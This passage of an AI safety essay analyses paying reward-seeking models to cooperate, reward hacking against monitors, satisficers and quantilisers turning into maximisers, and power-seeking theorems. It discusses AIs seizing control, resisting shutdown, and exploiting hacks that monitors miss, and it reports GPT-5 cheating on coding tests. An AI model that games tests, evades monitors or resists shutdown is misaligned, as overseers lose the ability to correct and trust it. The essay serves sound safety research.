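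The fraction has a definite meaning. Let the neutral outcome be worth 0 to the model and its favourite cheap outcome 1, so that the payment is worth 0.99. If the model gives probability *c* to the developer keeping the promise, cooperation is worth 0.99*c*. If it could seize control with probability *p*, and otherwise get the neutral outcome, the attempt is worth *p*. The model should therefore cooperate as long as

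*p* < 0.99*c*.

A model that fully trusts the developer to pay would need a 99% chance of success before it rebelled, while one that thinks the developer will pay only 60% of the time would need about 59%.

This model is still a maximiser, since it picks whichever option it values more. The payment makes cooperation worth almost as much to the model as anything else it could get, but only if gaining control would bring it nothing better than its favourite of the outcomes that are cheap to provide.

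The same reasoning applies to reward hacking if the developer also gives no reward to a model caught cheating. Suppose an honest attempt passes half the time, while a hack always passes unless the developer detects it. With an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, hacking earns more on average if the chance of detection is below 50%. If the model instead gets 0.99 for any uncaught attempt and another 0.01 for a pass, hacking earns more only if the chance of detection is below 0.5%.

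Language models that Zhong and colleagues used as monitors caught 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench. That detection rate might not deter a model with an ordinary reward, but it would easily deter the satiated one. But a model may know which hacks the monitor tends to miss, and any bonus at all makes an undetectable hack worthwhile. Redwood Research therefore suggests dropping the bonus and relying on the model's other motives for work that people can't easily check, such as AI safety research.

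### Would a satiated model still work, and what else might it want?

People who commented on drafts of the proposal disagreed most about whether a satiated model would become lazy. Reward may be what keeps a model working after its code has failed the tests ten times. Redwood Research replies that developers can measure any loss of quality before they deploy the model widely, and might fix it with a little more training. But training a model to work hard for a small bonus could teach it to care more about the bonus, so that the original reward no longer satisfies it.

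A second, more theoretical reply is that satiation may reduce usefulness most in the models where it adds the least safety. A perfectly single-minded reward-seeker would work as hard for the last 0.01 of reward as for a whole point, because the guaranteed part is the same whatever it does. If satiation makes a model put in less effort, the model is probably less single-minded about reward, and it may be less likely to seize control to get it.

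The model may also have ambitions that no cheap payment can satisfy. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motives are 90% cheap to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once the cheap motives were satisfied, the ambitious ones would drive its behaviour, although it would still be reluctant to risk its payment by getting caught. Developers therefore need evidence that nearly all of the model's unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, which is much harder to get than evidence that some of them are. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't provide this evidence because it doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from one that seeks reward to protect another goal.

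Finding out what a model wants may be the biggest practical obstacle. The proposal reports an informal trial that offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice between a guaranteed charity donation and a 90% chance of something cheap that it wanted. The model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose the donation in one conversation and refused both options in the other. This could mean that it had no such preferences, or that it thought admitting to them would look bad. The trial did not test whether satiation reduces hacking.

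Repeated offers also work only if the model wants something the developer can give or withhold on each task. If it wants the developer to store its weights permanently, for example, the developer will either do so or not, and can't honestly offer a different outcome each time.

Satiating a model would also hinder safety research, because the model would misbehave less often and researchers would have fewer natural examples of misbehaviour to study. The public would also see less evidence of the risk. Redwood Research accepts these drawbacks because it does not want to recommend deliberately increasing the danger from present systems.

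Redwood Research would prefer developers to avoid giving AIs unintended motives, and recommends satiation mainly for early systems that can't yet overpower their developers. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that many AIs with such motives would settle for modest or trivial payments, but that vastly superhuman ones would still pose an enormous risk of loss of control. For those AIs, *p* in the inequality above would be close to 1, so even a payment worth 0.99 would no longer be enough.

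## Would a limited agent stay limited, and would it still seek power?

A limit on maximisation is useful only if the agent's own decisions leave it in place. An agent that can rewrite its code, or build another agent to do its work, may remove the limit without breaking any of its rules. Thresholds are especially vulnerable to this kind of removal.

### An easy way to meet a threshold

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argued that a satisficer able to modify itself can reach its threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. If *U* is its utility, then

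E[*U* if the agent maximises] ≥ E[*U* if the agent satisfices],

because a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Suppose a satisficer has found a complicated plan that meets its threshold. It could instead become a maximiser and leave the planning to its new self, which would do at least as well. If rewriting itself is simpler than carrying out the plan, the satisficer may well take that route. Armstrong allowed one exception, where other agents punish maximisers specifically.

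The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, but not that the satisficer will do it. One reader asked why an agent that already expected to meet its threshold would switch. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the threshold, whereas remaining a satisficer may not. His argument is therefore strongest for an agent that has not yet found an acceptable plan.

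Preventing the agent from editing its own code would not solve the problem, because it could still build a separate maximiser. Another reader thought this the more realistic danger. Building a maximiser that gathers as many resources as it can is a simple way to meet many targets, and that maximiser may keep going after the satisficer has met its target.

### Sally on the game show

A reader called BruceyB described a case in which switching is the only way to meet the threshold. Sally the Satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9 and, if she turns them down, offers her 10.

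| How Sally decides | If she loses the toss | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a satisficer, she accepts the 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| As a maximiser, she waits for the 10 | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, staying a satisficer gives her 8.5, which is below her target, while becoming a maximiser gives her exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

The case depends on the target being as high as possible. If Sally turned down the first prize with probability *p*, she would expect 8.5 + 0.5*p* paperclips, so she can reach 9 only by always turning it down. With a target of 8.8, she would still have a reason to change her rule, but turning down the prize 60% of the time would be enough. With a target of 8.5 or less, she would have no reason to change it.

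Sally also wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she followed *updateless decision theory*, under which agents choose a whole strategy in advance instead of one move at a time. She would then plan from the start to turn down the 9. Armstrong took this as support for his view, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser here. It might even rewrite itself as a precaution if it doubted it could work out every strategy in advance. A reader replied that the updateless agent is still closer to a satisficer, because it can use its old tie-breaking rule whenever several strategies meet the threshold.

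Other readers objected that the result depends on what "satisficer" means. If Sally's utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, both ways of playing have an expected utility of 8.5, so she gains nothing by switching. But this Sally already maximises her capped utility. Armstrong accepted the distinction and concluded that the original kind of satisficer tends to become a maximiser, while the capped kind already is one.

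In the most useful reply, a reader proposed adding an upper limit, so that the agent is content only if its expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. Such an agent would usually have a reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser would overshoot. But the limit discourages maximising only when the maximum is above it. On the game show, nobody can expect more than 9 paperclips, so the agent could become a maximiser without exceeding its limit.

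### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it approves of building another agent that decides in the same way. *Reflective stability* is a stronger condition. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that think similarly in that respect, and will change itself only in ways that preserve that way of thinking.

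An agent that cares only about paperclips is stable in this sense, because it builds only agents that also care about paperclips. A satisficer is normally consistent but not stable, since it accepts another satisficer and may accept a maximiser too. Sally isn't even consistent, because her own rule doesn't meet her target.

Arbital points out that an agent can lose its limit without being completely rewritten. At many steps in its reasoning, a satisficer could as easily choose the highest-ranking solution as a random high-ranking one, and it has no reason to prefer the random one. A designer could prevent this by running every step on fixed algorithms that are known not to maximise, and by forbidding the agent to build anything more complicated than a pocket calculator. But that would rule out much of the work people want from AI agents, including most programming.

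### Adding an upper limit

Armstrong later studied the upper limit with a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which acts so that its expected utility falls between two bounds, like an agent with an aspiration range. Suppose the agent will see two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receive the one it picks. Picking at random gives 1/2 on average, and always picking the larger gives 2/3. An agent with bounds just below and just above 1/2 can pick at random but can't become a maximiser.

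*Agents that don't become maximisers* (2017) explains why the upper bound makes a difference. A satisficer that accepts one policy must also accept any policy with higher expected utility, so maximising is acceptable to it whenever any policy is. With an upper bound, the policy with higher expected utility may be unacceptable.

Such an agent can behave very differently from a maximiser. In one of the post's examples, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10. One is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. It wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. It can get this by choosing 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, for an expected utility of 5. No maximiser could have these preferences, because they are circular.

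The agent could also wait to see which action is unavailable, take the action worth 5 if it remains, and otherwise toss a coin between those worth 0 and 10. But if the three utilities were 0, 4 and 11, waiting might leave it with 0 and 4, and no way of choosing between those averages more than 4. It would therefore have reason to commit in advance to some rule that averages 5. Armstrong described the design as highly unstable and expected it to usually turn into something else very quickly.

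The agent could also become a maximiser of a different quantity. If it knows exactly what each policy will produce, it can stay within its bounds by maximising a new utility that is 1 when *U* is between them and 0 otherwise. This new utility is capped, and if the agent's world later became uncertain, it would work to remove any remaining doubt that *U* was within the bounds.

Such an agent may also avoid information. If its expected utility is within bounds and a video would show whether its actual utility is above or below them, it has a reason not to watch. As with other aspirations, the agent can also meet its bounds by mixing an extreme policy with a deliberately inefficient one, and Armstrong conceded that this made the design no real improvement on a satisficer. One reader suggested bounding the variance too, which would exclude many such mixtures, but not an extreme policy that reliably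 lands within the bounds.

### Neither helping nor resisting

Before he added the upper bound, Armstrong tried to specify directly what a limited agent should not do. *Defining a limited satisficer* requires that a satisficer with utility *u* would not effectively help an agent that maximises *u*, which rules out building one, and would not effectively resist an agent that minimises *u*.

An ordinary threshold agent fails the second condition. As a reader observed, if the minimiser pushed it below its threshold, it would use all its resources to fight back. Armstrong answered that the threshold should vary with how hard *u* is to increase, so that the agent gives up when success becomes difficult.

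He then sketched a way to produce such an agent using two others. The first agent designs the satisficer, and its goal is to make *u* high and another utility, *v*, low. The second agent's goal is to make *v* high, with a small weight on *u*, and it can veto the design. The first agent does not know what *u* or *v* is when it designs the satisficer. It has no reason to propose a satisficer that would raise *v*, and the second agent would veto one that lowered *v*. The resulting satisficer should achieve *u* and change almost nothing else.

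One objection was that a satisficer might destroy what people value without affecting *v*, if none of the possible versions of *v* resembled human values. Armstrong replied that killing or disabling everyone would change the second agent's prospects, because almost any *v* would be easier to pursue with less human opposition. The sketch also relies on two maximisers to design and check the limited agent, and they would have to be confined to those jobs.

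### What would a quantiliser build?

To test whether a limited agent stays limited, we can add an eleventh action to the ten-action example, which is to build a maximiser and let it choose. The maximiser takes the exploit, so this action has a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of −10. Suppose this action has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base distribution, taken equally from the nine honest actions.

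| Design | Chance of building a maximiser |
|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.1% |
| Threshold of 7, equal chances | 20% |
| Threshold of 7, in proportion to base probability | 0.3% |
| Exact aspiration of 8 | 0% to 37% |
| KL penalty with β = 5 | 1.5% |
| Best-of-6 | 0.6% |
| Quantiliser with *q* = 0.23 | 0.4% |

The exact aspiration gives the agent a reason to avoid building the maximiser, which would earn 20 instead of 8, but the agent can still build one some of the time and take low-scoring actions otherwise. The quantiliser is not specifically designed to avoid maximisers, but it seldom builds one because it can make any action at most 1/*q* times as likely as in the base distribution. Arbital counts this as progress towards stable mild optimisation, since a quantiliser does not treat becoming a maximiser as just another acceptable option.

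A small chance per decision can still add up. Over 200 such choices, an agent sampling from the base distribution would have an 18% chance of building at least one maximiser, and the quantiliser would have a 58% chance. One may be enough, because it keeps acting after the quantiliser has finished.

The protection also depends on how often actions drawn from the base distribution build powerful optimisers. Arbital notes that a sufficiently intelligent human might eventually get lazy and build an advanced AI to do the work. A base distribution drawn from the behaviour of AI engineers would routinely include training reward-maximising systems.

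Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* that quantilisation probably doesn't *tile*, meaning that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve its own algorithm when it improves itself or builds new agents. This is compatible with Arbital's point. The base distribution may make maximisers rare, but the quantiliser ranks possible successors by proxy reward, like any other option, and keeping the same *q* and base distribution does not in itself raise a successor's rank.

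Keeping *q* without also keeping the base distribution would not be enough. Suppose each new agent quantilises at 0.23 but uses its predecessor's behaviour as its base distribution. The second agent then samples from about the top 5% (0.23²) of the original distribution, and the third from about the top 1.2%. In the original ten-action example, the chance of the exploit rises from 4.3% to 19% and then to 82%, even though every agent uses the same *q*.

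### Counting goals

An agent that stayed limited could still be dangerous if it sought power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many limited agents would tend to do so. Seeking power here means moving to positions that keep many outcomes possible. This usually includes staying switched on, because an agent that is switched off can do nothing.

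Earlier work by Turner and others had shown that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. The newer theorem replaces the assumption of optimality with *retargetability*. A decision rule with adjustable parameters, such as the utility of each outcome, is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if, whenever its parameters make it favour A, rearranging them can make it favour B. If each setting that favours A can be rearranged into *n* settings that favour B, with no duplicates, then at least *n* times as many arrangements favour B as favour A.

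Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so a maximiser goes right in those four.

The table compares this with other rules. The satisficer is equally likely to choose any outcome worth at least 3, and the quantiliser's base distribution gives each outcome a probability of one third.

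| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Quantiliser, *q* = 2/3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Random choice of outcome | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |

Turner and Tadepalli say that under the satisficer, too, survival is more likely than death in two thirds of the arrangements, but their figures show this in only two of the six, with ties in the other four. The theorem still holds, because no arrangement makes death more likely.

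The last column shows why restraint makes so little difference. Each rule depends only on the utilities, and across the six arrangements each outcome has each utility equally often, so the average chance of each outcome is one third, however hard the agent maximises. If survival led to 500 outcomes instead of two, the average chance of survival would be 500/501 under all five rules.

Turner and Tadepalli prove a version of this for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. But their result for quantilisers assumes a uniform base distribution, which nobody proposes to use. Suppose the base distribution comes from people who accept being switched off 98% of the time and choose each of two other outcomes 1% of the time. A quantiliser with *q* = 0.5 can at most double the combined 2% probability of those two outcomes, so it accepts being switched off at least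 96% of the time under all six arrangements. Lowering the threshold doesn't give the protection against power-seeking that a trusted base distribution does.

### From most goals to one agent

The theorem counts possible goals but does not show how likely training is to produce each one. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI. The results are not a concern if the agent's goals match human interests, if its decision rule isn't retargetable, or if the rule can be retargeted only between immediate actions, not final outcomes.

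They do expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the early deep-learning method DQN never learned to leave the first room, so changing its reward could not make it aim for anything outside. Go-Explore explores far better and can reach many more outcomes, and changing its reward can redirect it to them. They acknowledge that extending this to real-world AI systems is speculative. The extension assumes that different rewards produce different internal goals and that the agent has learned to plan for them.

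*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the inference from a claim about most goals to a claim about any particular agent. It addresses the earlier theorem about optimal agents, but the newer theorem also counts rearranged goals. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would prefer robbery if the two values were swapped. That doesn't make the person's honesty a matter of luck, because upbringing and learning don't assign values at random. Likewise, an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if those values were rearranged.

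Thorstad's other main example replaces the single "switched off" outcome with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states. Once there, an agent counts sheep and can never leave. With enough states, the counting argument implies that most goals favour Dreamland. In the Pac-Man case, 500 harmless ways of being switched off would reduce the average chance of survival from 2/3 to 2/502. If agents behaved this way, designers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland. If a sensible agent would instead see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, we could predict little about its behaviour from the number of states.

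This is a serious objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is a weaker objection to the narrower conclusion that replacing a maximiser with a satisficer does not give the agent a tendency to accept being switched off. That tendency would have to come from its goals, its base distribution or an explicit safety rule.

Thorstad also distinguishes between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad expects language models to show similar restraint, and reports that GPT-4o refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a chat reply is weak evidence of what a model does when its reward depends on breaking a rule. GPT-5 often cheated on impossible coding tasks despite strict instructions. Cheating on a test is still far less extreme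 than disempowering humanity, and the counting argument doesn't show that models would go that far.

### Modest goals and the off switch

An agent with a limited goal might still seek power if that goal conflicts with what people want. A reader of the SatisfIA team's work gave the example of an AI that wants only a few trillion paperclips. If people would switch the AI off when they learned of this goal, its most reliable way to get the paperclips might be to remove their ability to interfere.

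How strong this incentive is depends on the design. Suppose an AI will certainly finish its task unless people switch it off first.

| Design | 3% chance of being switched off | 10% chance of being switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of 1 for success, maximised | Gains by resisting | Gains by resisting |
| At least a 95% chance of success | Already meets its threshold | Must at least halve the chance |
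| Exactly a 90% chance of success | Must sometimes fail on purpose | Already meets its target |

An agent with a threshold needs to resist being switched off only if the risk of shutdown would push its expected utility below the threshold. Armstrong gave a similar answer to a reader who worried that an agent with two bounds would gather endless resources to be surer of staying within them. If the bounds are 0.8 and 1, a policy with a 90% chance of achieving a utility of 1 already has an expected utility of 0.9, so the agent needs nothing more. But neither a threshold nor a pair of bounds prevents an agent from gathering resources or disabling its off switch. Another reader suggested that a satisficer would prefer to make modest requests, since an attempt to take over the world could provoke resistance and fail.

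Heitzig's group agreed that conflicting goals are a severe problem, but denied that Turner's counting argument covers their designs, because their agents use safety criteria to choose among the plans that meet an aspiration. The theorem covers only rules based on expected utility alone, so it doesn't apply to these agents. But the protection then comes from the safety criteria rather than the aspiration.

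The group would have the AI refuse the paperclip task because they think an AI's goals come directly or indirectly from the tasks people give it. On this view, a conflict between an AI and humanity is really a conflict between the person who set the task and everyone else. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan, and the group expects the jury would reject almost every task that called for maximising something. This would deal with goals that someone openly assigns. It would protect less against goals that a model acquires in training, such as pleasing its grader, because no one would have submitted those to the jury.
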